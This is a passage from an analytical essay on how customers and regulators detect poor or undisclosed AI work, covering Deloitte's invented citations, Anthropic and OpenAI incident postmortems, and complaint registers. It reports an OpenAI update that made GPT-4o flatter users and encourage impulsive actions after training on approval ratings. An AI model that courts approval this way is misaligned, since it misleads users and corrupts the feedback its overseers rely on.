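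Few customer complaints are as strong as this one. Several students complained to the people responsible while the course was running, and they could point to specific slides. Yet the only concession in published accounts is the promised final class, and the university was using AI material again the next year.

The students had shown that the course used AI, and the university answered that AI was allowed. To get further, the students would have had to show that the teaching was poor. One student estimated that about 5% of the content was useful. That may be fair, but beginners in programming would struggle to judge that because they don't know what a good course would have covered. A better test would have been to give the same exam, marked by outsiders, to these students and a similar group taught by people.

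Leaving was not an attractive option either. James told the Guardian that he was midway through his career and "stuck with this course". The government was funding the apprenticeship, so the students probably had no fees to withhold.

### Different rules for students and staff

The students were particularly annoyed that the university restricted their own use of AI. Its guidelines, which Wilkins quotes, forbid them from outsourcing academic work "to AI or another human". James said that students who handed in AI-generated work would be "kicked out of the uni".

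The usual penalty is milder than that. Under the University of Staffordshire's *Academic Conduct Procedure prior to September 2026*, which applied when the story broke, a student normally fails the assessment or module for a first offence and can try again if an opportunity exists. Expulsion is for serious cases, normally a second or third offence. But any instance of contract cheating, which means getting a third party to do an assessment, counts as serious. The procedure allows the university to treat unauthorised AI use as a form of contract cheating, so James could be right if a panel took a strict view. Its replacement, the *Academic Conduct Procedure For Study*, has the same wording on AI.

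There is a reasonable case for treating staff differently from students, because an assignment is supposed to show what the student has learned, while a slide only has to teach. But this doesn't answer the complaint that the slides taught badly. Northeastern University in the United States, where a student asked for her tuition fees back after catching a professor using ChatGPT, has an AI policy that covers both staff and students. Nolan (2025) reports that it requires both groups to check AI output regularly for accuracy, and to credit AI in scholarly publications and wherever else attribution is required.

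A student who has only a suspicion and a detector result is in a much weaker position than James. *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), published by the OIA, the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, describes such a case. An MBA student complained that dissertation feedback was too generic to be useful and said a detection tool had classed the feedback as partly AI-generated. The university said that no AI was involved and that markers followed a template. The OIA rejected the complaint. According to Library Learning Space (2025), it thought the university could reasonably give more weight to the marker's account than to the detector.

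The OIA was being consistent, since it also warns universities against relying too heavily on detectors when they accuse students. But universities have much better access to evidence than students do. Staffordshire can call in a student it suspects and ask detailed questions about the work, while the MBA student had no power to question the marker.

### Invented books in a government report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The fee was about A$440,000, or US$290,000, according to Newsday (2025). The department put the report on its website in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of references that seemed to be wrong. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released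 this list with its letters to Deloitte.

The list included two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, which Deloitte had cited on six pages. Crawford confirmed that neither existed. A 2012 article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. Deloitte had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under an invented title to support a point about designing software in modules, but the journalist noted that Carney was arguing against excessive conditions in the welfare system. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

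Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. Near the end of the project, its staff had given AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations, and told them to complete the citations in the required style. Staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte said it had reviewed the output but missed some of the mistakes.

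Parts of this explanation are plausible. Crawford had written blog posts with titles similar to those of the invented books, so a model told to complete a citation may have turned a blog post into a book, with a publisher and page numbers. The citation of Carney's article had the correct author, journal and volume but the wrong title. If Deloitte's account is complete, AI did little of the writing. Outsiders can't check that, because an invented reference shows that somebody used AI carelessly but not how much of the report AI produced.

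### Why a welfare scholar caught the errors

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the media. Accounting Times reports that he had come across more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues.

The department's officials could have looked up every footnote, but they had hired Deloitte partly so that they wouldn't have to. Someone outside the field can't tell from a citation alone whether an unfamiliar book exists. Rudge could tell something was wrong because the report attributed major works he had never heard of to people he knew. He didn't need to be better than the department at recognising AI prose, or even to read the report's analysis closely.

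His complaint was also easy to verify. Rudge may have had a stake in the outcome, since Deloitte had misrepresented his colleagues, but nobody had to trust him, because the journalist could ask Crawford whether she had written the books.

None of this would have happened if the department had kept the report private. Many consultants' reports go only to the client, so outside specialists can't read them.

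### What Deloitte told its client

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's computer code, but nobody had told it about the use of AI in the citations. In its letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that it had since informed its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. The client disputed this a week later, saying that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never mentioned that AI was to blame.

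The department had a contract and could phone the consultants, yet it says it did not learn the cause from Deloitte's apology. An ordinary customer who asks a firm whether it used AI can't expect a better answer. Deloitte also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. In its list of changes to the corrected report, which appeared in October, Deloitte disclosed the code analysis but not the AI work on citations.

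Deloitte's account of its checks changed too. In September it said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte agreed to repay it, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). It maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, but its own chief risk officer ran the review behind that claim. The department therefore got some of its money back without an independent assessment of whether the analysis was sound.

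Rudge's complaint achieved more than the students' did, although they had complained earlier and more directly. One reason is that the university could defend using AI for slides, but Deloitte had no defence for citing books that don't exist. The department also had a specific payment to reclaim, and the newspaper coverage embarrassed both it and Deloitte.

### More consultancy reports with errors

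Similar cases followed. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province in which Deloitte attached real researchers' names to studies that did not exist. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, writes that KPMG withdrew a report about AI agents in June 2026 after several organisations, including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service, said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. Like Rudge, these organisations had knowledge that an ordinary reader lacked, because the claims were about their own use of AI.

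PwC's faulty reports were marketing papers for its Middle East business, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* dates them between 2024 and 2026, so some of the errors may have been public for well over a year before the press reported them. Readers of free marketing material have little reason to check its footnotes, and they can't ask for a refund.

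In a New Zealand dispute, by contrast, the client found fault with the substance. Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written "large chunks" of a $435,000 Deloitte report on the city council's staffing. Cross (2026) reports in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* that the Deloitte report counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by $21.5 million. A council can check such figures against its own records, so this part of the report was not really a credence good. People also count staff twice, so these errors alone don't show that AI was responsible.

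| Case | Who objected | What they could point to | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffordshire course | Students | A synthetic voice, file names, mixed spelling | A promise of human lecturers for the last class |
| Deloitte, Australia | An outside scholar | Invented references | Refund of about 22% |
| KPMG report on AI | Organisations described in it | False claims about themselves | KPMG withdrew the report |
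| Deloitte, Wellington | The client's mayor | Double-counted staff, overstated expenses | No refund by early September 2026 |

The errors in Wellington sound more serious than a wrong footnote, yet Deloitte had not offered a refund. This may be partly because the fine print included a warning that the report's assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. Such a warning can make it hard for a client who finds real errors to show that the consultant broke a promise.

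### What happens when the slips become rare

*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero warned in June 2026 that invented citations were increasing. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such warnings. Known cases could also increase because more people use AI or check citations, even if newer models invent references less often.

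If models improve, this way of catching undisclosed AI use could quickly become less effective. Suppose a report has 100 references, each with the same independent chance of being invented, and a specialist reader spots one in ten of the invented ones.

| Chance that a given reference is invented | Chance that the report has at least one | Chance that the specialist catches at least one |
|---|---|---|
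| 5% | 99% | 39% |
| 1% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

Ten such specialists reading independently would raise the last figure only to about 6%. Real errors tend to cluster, because one careless session with an AI tool can produce many bad footnotes. A bad report would therefore be easier to catch than calculated here, and more reports would have no invented references.

Fewer slips may mean that the work itself is better. A model that stops inventing books may also reason more accurately, and customers would then have less need of the warning signs. But firms can also remove the signs without improving anything else. Staffordshire could have renamed the files, corrected the spelling and replaced the faulty voice recording in an afternoon, and the lessons would have been just as shallow. A consultancy can use software to check whether every cited work exists. Firms have a strong reason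 to fix these slips first, because customers can use them to detect the AI.

Checking that a source exists would also miss errors like the one with Carney's article. With its title corrected, the citation would have led to a real article that, on the journalist's reading, was about something else. To catch that error, somebody has to read the article and compare it with the claim. Rudge could do that in his own field, but it takes far longer than noticing an unfamiliar book by a colleague, and nobody was paying him to do it.

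Once the obvious slips are gone, people who can compare the work with something else would most easily notice a loss of depth or accuracy. Council staff can check work against their own payroll, and a lecturer who takes over the next module can see what the students don't know. Employers may find out too, but only after the students have finished the course. For a legal or technical review, the client could pay a second specialist to redo a few randomly chosen parts without seeing the first firm's answers. That would catch weak work by people or AI, even if nothing in the work showed how it was produced.

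## User reports of faulty chatbots at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders can rarely check whether a complaint about AI is right. But after users complained about the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published accounts of what had gone wrong. The accounts give dates and causes, so outsiders can compare the complaints with known faults. These cases concern changes to an AI product, not the replacement of people. They also can't show what share of all complaints is correct, because companies are more likely to publish such an account when they have found a fault.

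### Three faults at Anthropic in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that run Claude:

- A routing fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A fault in how Claude chooses each next word sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration.

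The routing fault initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Then a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made it much more common. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The dates below come from the postmortem and from Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

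| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the first fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault began | 0 |
| 25–26 August | The other two faults began | 20–21 |
| 29 August | The routine change spread the routing fault, and negative reports spiked | 24 |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers | 26 |
| 2 September | Anthropic reversed the configuration error | 28 |
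| 4 September | Anthropic began fixing the routing | 30 |
| 12 September | Anthropic said it had identified the root causes | 38 |
| 17 September | Anthropic declared the incident over, with the postmortem published | 43 |

Some users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

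A hypothetical example shows why the early reports were hard to interpret. Suppose users normally dislike 5% of answers but dislike 30% of answers affected by a fault. A fault in 0.8% of requests raises the overall share of disliked answers from 5% to 5.2%, which is easy to miss. A fault in 16% of requests raises it to 9%.

The reports also contradicted each other, though all of them could be right. Once the wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer the follow-up messages too, so some Claude users got many bad answers in a row while others saw nothing unusual. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to any single cause.

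Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The test results were also noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routine change, because it had no clear way to match reports to recent changes.

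Specific complaints helped most. After Anthropic removed the word-selection fault from Haiku 3.5, it noticed user reports about Opus 3 that matched the same fault, and removed it there too. An engineer can search for a Thai word in an English answer, but not for a general feeling that Claude has got worse.

Users who noticed a decline that August could therefore have been right even if they were wrong about the cause. Anthropic denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify that denial, but the three faults can explain the complaints without any such reduction.

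### Good ratings for a flattering model

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's most widely used model, excessively flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use prepared tasks in areas such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they didn't explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company chose to release the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions.

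The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

By then the flattery was a big story, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up" in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the company had also been monitoring usage and internal signals, so the complaints may not have been the only reason for the reversal.

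User ratings probably helped cause the problem as well as hide it. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. If a company trains a model to earn approval, high approval in a later trial is weak evidence that the answers are good.

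The same user can give a misleading rating and later make a useful complaint, because the rating reflects one answer and the complaint draws on many. Someone who asks about a poor business plan may enjoy the praise and click thumbs-up. A few days later, the user may notice that ChatGPT praises every plan, or see screenshots of it praising other people's terrible ideas. OpenAI's accounts of the update don't track individual users, so most of those who complained may never have liked it.

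Complaints from a small minority also become visible only at a large scale. Suppose one user in 1,000 is upset enough to complain. A trial with 10,000 users would produce ten complaints, which would hardly affect an average. At the same rate, the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time would produce 500,000 complaints, even if most users still liked the model.

At Taobao, by contrast, customers' ratings of AI chats fell even though about as many customers had their problems solved as before. So a firm can't correct its ratings by assuming customers are always too generous or always too harsh.

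### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic faced another wave of complaints in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes that overlapped or followed each other closely.

| Change to Claude Code | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
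| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Anthropic told Claude to write less between steps and in final answers | 16 to 20 April | Code got worse, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce internally. The company later promised that more staff would use exactly the same version as customers. It said it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults because users had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

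Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency, but it did not give its full explanation until 23 April, 50 days after the first of the three changes.

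The complaints varied a lot in quality. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) describes an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, published on 2 April. Laurenzo concluded that Claude had been reasoning much less since February and had started editing code before researching the problem. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that one February change had only hidden the reasoning from view, but he acknowledged two other changes to how much Claude reasons, including the lower default in March. Laurenzo may therefore have overestimated the fall in reasoning but been right that the tool was working differently.

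On 12 April a company called BridgeMind made a more dramatic claim on much weaker evidence. It posted that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on the company's test, and said this proved that Anthropic had weakened the model. The AI researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had used six tasks and the second 30. On the tasks in both tests, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

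Anthropic had also fixed the reasoning bug two days before BridgeMind's post and didn't add the writing limits until four days after it. Unless BridgeMind had run its test earlier, none of the three known problems was active at the time. One of the most widely shared pieces of evidence was therefore unreliable, even though Claude Code had got worse that spring.

The lower default is the closest of the three to a firm's decision to replace human work. Anthropic made the change to reduce long waits, after its tests showed slightly lower intelligence but much faster answers. It told users about the change, and most of them kept the new setting, but it still reversed the decision after 34 days because of complaints. Customers can therefore sometimes persuade a firm to undo a deliberate trade-off as well as fix a bug. However, many of these customers used Claude Code for their work and could switch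 to OpenAI's competing tool, Codex.

### Goblins and a model under another name

A vague complaint can lead a company to a measurable fault. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company then looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The complaints prompted the search, but the researcher suggested counting those words, and their increased use probably doesn't explain all of the overfamiliarity.

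In August 2026 some users described a case much closer to an undisclosed substitution in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. They reported selecting GPT-5.6 Sol but finding a smaller model, GPT-5.5 mini, named in hidden data attached to the answers. The screen still showed GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that had answered. OpenAI staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of an account's activity, even for paying customers, but they wouldn't give details.

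The reply made the accusation more plausible, though it didn't confirm every report. Users could inspect the hidden data themselves as evidence of how the output was produced. A bank customer who receives an email from "Anna" has no similar label to check.

### When users become harder to please

OpenAI had a less clear-cut case in autumn 2025, when users increasingly reported that Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation by a dedicated OpenAI team. The team found no large fault that would explain a consistent decline, but it found several smaller ones. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

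Users had also connected Codex to more tools. In a growing share of sessions, Codex summarised the earlier conversation and continued from the summary, and doing this repeatedly made it less accurate. Users also complained about slow answers. OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall, but in a few of the reported sessions Codex kept retrying tasks with longer time limits. The complaints were therefore partly justified. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding no general decline, and outsiders couldn't repeat most of its checks.

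*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides better evidence that complaints can increase without any change in the product. It analyses 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and choose the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study covers votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and includes only models with fixed versions.

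They assume that a voter rejects both answers when

max(*q*<sub>A</sub>, *q*<sub>B</sub>) < *r*,

where *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> are the quality the voter sees in each answer and *r* is the lowest quality the voter will accept. Rejections can therefore rise because the answers get worse, because voters spot more flaws in them, or because voters expect more.

When people compared the same two unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% overall. In the 14 pairs that people had judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. But in 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. They seem to have raised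 their standards without getting worse at comparing answers.

This is strong evidence that the verdicts became harsher, but somewhat weaker evidence that only the voters had changed. The questions may have become harder, and the data didn't include their text. Controlling for language, topic and difficulty barely reduced the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month for easy English questions. For questions that recurred often, the estimate was similar but too imprecise to be conclusive. The voters were also volunteers interested in comparing AI, and nobody asked them whether a model had declined.

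Standards that rise by less than two points a month can't explain a sudden spike like the one on 29 August 2025, or the reaction to GPT-4o within three days. They could explain some complaints that build up over several months. But a firm can't dismiss a slow increase in complaints, because real quality can also decline gradually.

A comparison with something that hasn't changed can separate changes in a service from changes in how harshly people judge it. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher people had become. Adjusting for this reduced the average upward trend for 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A bank could make a similar comparison by continuing to send a random sample of enquiries to human staff and comparing the complaints from those customers with complaints from the rest.

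Outsiders can also run the same test on a chatbot every day. *GardenBench* (2026) recorded a fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on 26–27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced changes it had made to the model since its release. The timing may have been a coincidence, since the fall was small and scores fluctuate from day to day.

### What customers of a bank or a publisher lack

Users of AI tools had several advantages that other customers mostly don't have.

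| What helped | Users of a programming tool | Customers of a bank | Readers of novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Often every working day | Usually a few enquiries a year | Many read often, but seldom the same author |
| Repeated tasks | They can run the same task again | Enquiries differ, though customers can check a payment | Every book is different |
| Shared forums | Busy forums where people post logs and examples | Scattered posts, with account details kept private | Reviews, Goodreads and Reddit |
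| Company records | Detailed logs of requests and software changes | Chat and call records | Manuscripts and edits, but often no record of how the author wrote |
| A reason to investigate | Heavy users can move to a rival | Weaker if AI saves money and customers stay | Weak until accusations threaten sales or reputation |

Book readers come closest to the position of chatbot users when they compare notes on forums. People who suspected that *Shy Girl* was written with AI could discuss the same text, but they couldn't ask its author to write the chapter again under the same conditions. Hachette, the publisher, had no log that would show whether a person or a model wrote a given sentence.

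A bank has better records than a publisher, but its customers have less to compare. Someone who contacts support twice in a year can't tell whether a bad answer comes from a new system, a difficult question or bad luck. A business that sends the bank hundreds of similar payment queries would find it much easier to notice a change.

Whether the bank has a reason to investigate may matter even more. Anthropic wanted to fix its routing fault because the fault gave customers worse answers and didn't benefit the company. A bank that has replaced staff with AI may have accepted slightly worse service in return for lower costs. Its managers could then read an accurate complaint, find the conversation in their records and decide that the system was working as planned.

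A bank that wanted to learn from complaints could make them easier to check. OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. A bank could similarly link each complaint to the chat, any recent software changes, and a record of whether a person or an AI wrote the reply. Customers would then only have to describe what went wrong, without guessing whether AI had caused it.

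## Complaint registers as a route to regulators

A customer whose bank ignores a complaint can take it to a regulator or a consumer association. These bodies keep registers of complaints about thousands of firms, so they can notice patterns that no single customer could. In the first half of 2026, consumer associations across China received 985,928 complaints, and 26.79% of them were about after-sales service. The China Consumers Association published the figures in August and put AI customer service first on its list of current problems.

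### Chinese complaints about AI customer service

The association did not count AI complaints separately. Its analysis, much of which appears in 中新经纬's *中消协点名AI客服转人工不畅、网贷不规范催收等* (2026), sorts complaints into ten types, such as after-sales service, contracts and quality. The ten shares add up to 100%, and none is for AI. The association says only that complaints involving AI increased somewhat.

Some press accounts went further. China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) called it a "notable increase". *2026年上半年全国消协组织受理投诉情况分析显示——AI客服成消费投诉新热点* (2026), in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), moved straight from the after-sales figure to problems with AI, as if most of those complaints were about AI. 齐's *AI客服承诺不实、人工客服接入困难 中消协回应* (2026), in the People's Daily, treated AI customer service as one example of complaints about internet services,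 but the 122,922 complaints in that category also covered older problems.

China's market regulator recorded 6,969 complaints about automated customer service in e-commerce after-sales support in 2024, 56.3% more than the year before, according to China Daily. Complaints may have risen because the bots got worse, because firms used more of them, or because customers became better at recognising them.

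The association's examples are more informative than its totals. A man surnamed Gong wanted to buy a used car through a dealer's app. The dealer's AI agent told him the price of 28,700 yuan included the transfer and registration fees, so he paid a deposit of 2,000 yuan. A salesperson then asked for another 1,000 yuan for the transfer. In another case, a smart lock failed and a woman surnamed Wang was locked out with her family, including a six-month-old baby. She could reach only the lock company's AI agent, and after about 50 minutes she paid a locksmith.

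Some firms refuse to keep such promises, arguing that an AI's answers do not represent the company. The association disagrees and regards the output of a firm's own AI as part of its service. On that view, Gong needs to prove only that the dealer's agent made the promise, not that AI wrote it.

In all the published cases, the customers knew or believed they were dealing with AI. If the dealer's bot had passed for a human, Gong would probably still have complained about the 1,000 yuan, but as a price or contract dispute. When customers don't detect undisclosed AI, their complaints aren't recorded as being about AI. Complaints under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have the same weakness. A register of AI complaints will therefore mostly cover systems that are clumsy or openly labelled.

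Firms can also influence who complains. 经济日报 describes a Beijing customer who repeatedly failed to reach a human agent. When she threatened to complain to regulators, she was connected to one within five seconds. According to the newspaper, firms program their systems to escalate a chat when a customer uses such words. If so, the customers most likely to file a complaint get help before they do, while others give up. The register could then contain few complaints about a firm that gives most people poor service.

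Under a national standard that took effect on 1 September 2026, firms should offer a menu option for reaching a person, and their AI should automatically hand the customer over to one if the customer refuses to deal with it or has an emergency like Wang's. Complaints about not being able to reach a person could therefore fall even if the AI's answers don't improve.

### How the American complaint database works

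The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees banks and lenders in the United States, runs a much larger register. Customers can file a complaint online, by phone or by post. The bureau forwards it to the company, which should respond within 15 days, or within 60 if it needs more time. The company then reports whether it gave the customer money, some other remedy or only an explanation. Complaints appear in a public database, without personal details, once the company has responded or 15 days have passed.

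According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies responded on time to 99.6% of complaints in 2025, but 83% of complaints about checking or savings accounts ended with only an explanation. Another 10% ended with money for the customer and 5% with some other remedy. The bureau reviews how companies respond but does not verify what each customer alleged, so these figures can't show how many of the explanations were correct.

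In June 2023 the CFPB used complaints as evidence in a report on bank chatbots. It concluded that chatbots could help with basic questions but became less effective as questions got more complex, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Warns About Risks of Chatbot Use in Consumer Finance* (2023). National Law Review adds that the bureau warned about "doom loops", in which a customer keeps getting unhelpful answers and can't reach a person.

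The complaints helped the bureau identify kinds of harm, but they couldn't show how common each one was. The bureau estimated that about 98 million Americans used a financial company's chatbot in 2022, but it is impossible to tell from complaints alone whether 1% of them had a serious problem or only 0.01%. Many of those chatbots followed simple rules, so the findings are also a poor guide to how well current ones work.

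Outsiders can no longer easily repeat this kind of review with new complaints, because in August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing customers' own accounts of what happened. Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives* lists the 15 fields that remain in the public database, including the product, the issue, the company and its response. None of them records whether AI was involved, and without the accounts, researchers can't find new chatbot complaints by searching for the word "chatbot". The bureau still collects the accounts and can share complaint information with other regulators.

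The CFPB argued that the accounts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that publishing them needlessly harmed companies' reputations. These are good reasons not to use the accounts to estimate how common a problem is, but weaker reasons to hide them from people looking for leads, because an investigator can learn from a single detailed account which records to ask for. In NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, Ruth Susswein of the advocacy group Consumer Action says hiding the details will let problems grow.

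### More complaints and fewer staff

The CFPB received 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 and 19 times as many as in 2019. Of these, 88% were about credit reports. The bureau attributes the growth to several causes, including firms that promise to repair people's credit scores, social media influencers and AI tools that act for consumers. In June 2026 the CFPB said it could not treat the data as a reliable reflection of the market unless it fixed these problems.

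Complaints about everything other than credit reports also roughly quadrupled, from about 200,000 in 2019 to 829,000 in 2025, so credit reports don't fully explain the increase. Complaining may simply have become easier. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre (2026) received 50.7% more complaints and submissions in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. It pointed to digital filing and people's growing awareness of their rights, and its director mentioned that consumers increasingly use AI.

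Many of the American complaints may be fabricated, but the evidence for this comes largely from the companies being complained about. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud, and a single credit reporting agency accounted for more than 90% of them. Either that agency receives far more fraudulent complaints than its competitors or it uses the label more freely. The CFPB doesn't publish these complaints, so a company that wrongly calls a complaint fraudulent keeps it out of public view.

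Some of the many complaints clearly helped the people who filed them. The three national credit reporting agencies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with a remedy other than money, such as a corrected record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. However, companies had used this category inconsistently, and some may have found it cheaper to delete a disputed entry than to check it.

The bureau meanwhile has fewer people to look for patterns. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the bureau's staff had shrunk from 1,700 to fewer than 1,200 by May 2026, and that it had proposed keeping only 556. Of those, 81 would handle complaints. At the 2025 volume, each would be responsible for about 82,000 complaints a year, or roughly 330 per working day. Software can forward most complaints without anyone reading them, but someone still has to ask whether, for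 example, 200 similar answers from one bank came from the same faulty chatbot.

Complaints rose 108% from 2024 to 2025, while the money customers received rose only 12%, to about $105 million. Former CFPB employees told WTOP that companies may be betting that the bureau won't enforce the rules. Another explanation is that most of the growth came from credit reporting complaints, which almost never end with a payment.

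### Whether complaints predict violations

Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls the CFPB's complaint system a "critical early warning system" for state attorneys general and financial regulators. Researchers have tested similar claims in other fields by comparing complaints with what inspectors later found.

David Stevenson's *Nursing Home Consumer Complaints and Quality of Care* (2006) used national data on American nursing homes and found that homes with more complaints tended to have more violations at their next inspection. Inspectors may have looked harder at homes they knew had attracted complaints, which would make complaints seem more predictive than they are. But residents and their families see the care every day, so they are well placed to notice when something is wrong.

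The evidence that restaurant reviews can help regulators is weaker. In *Where Not to Eat?* (2013), Kang and colleagues used Yelp reviews from Seattle to tell restaurants with severe hygiene violations from those with none, and were right about 82% of the time. Kristen Altenburger and Daniel Ho reanalysed the data in 2019 and pointed out that the original test used only the 612 inspections, out of about 13,000, with extremely good or bad results. On the full set, adding reviews did not significantly improve predictions based on the city's own inspection history.

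Diners can see a dirty table but not the temperature of the fridge. Similarly, a shopper waiting for a refund can't see who wrote Anna's reply. A regulator would therefore need to test complaints about AI against a random sample of firms, including ordinary ones, and check whether the complaints add anything to what it already knows.

### The GM ignition switch and the Firestone tyres

America's vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected drivers' complaints for decades and can order recalls. In some General Motors cars built in the 2000s, a weak ignition switch let the key slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, and the airbags could fail to inflate in a crash. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

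*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), a report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, examined what had gone wrong. Before the recall, NHTSA had received more than 9,000 complaints about the affected models, but fewer than 100 mentioned an injury or death. One employee initially screened the complaints about all makes of car and passed on about one in ten. NHTSA received around 78,000 complaints in 2014, so that employee had to screen more than 300 per working day.

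NHTSA's staff considered investigating the airbags in 2007 and looked at them again in 2010, but did not open an investigation. They did not understand that the airbags depended on the position of the switch, so stalling engines and failed airbags looked like separate problems. A Wisconsin state trooper had identified the switch as a possible cause of one fatal crash, but NHTSA overlooked this. The inspector general also found that NHTSA did not check whether manufacturers' safety reports were complete. GM had known more than it told the regulator, and in 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over concealing the defect.

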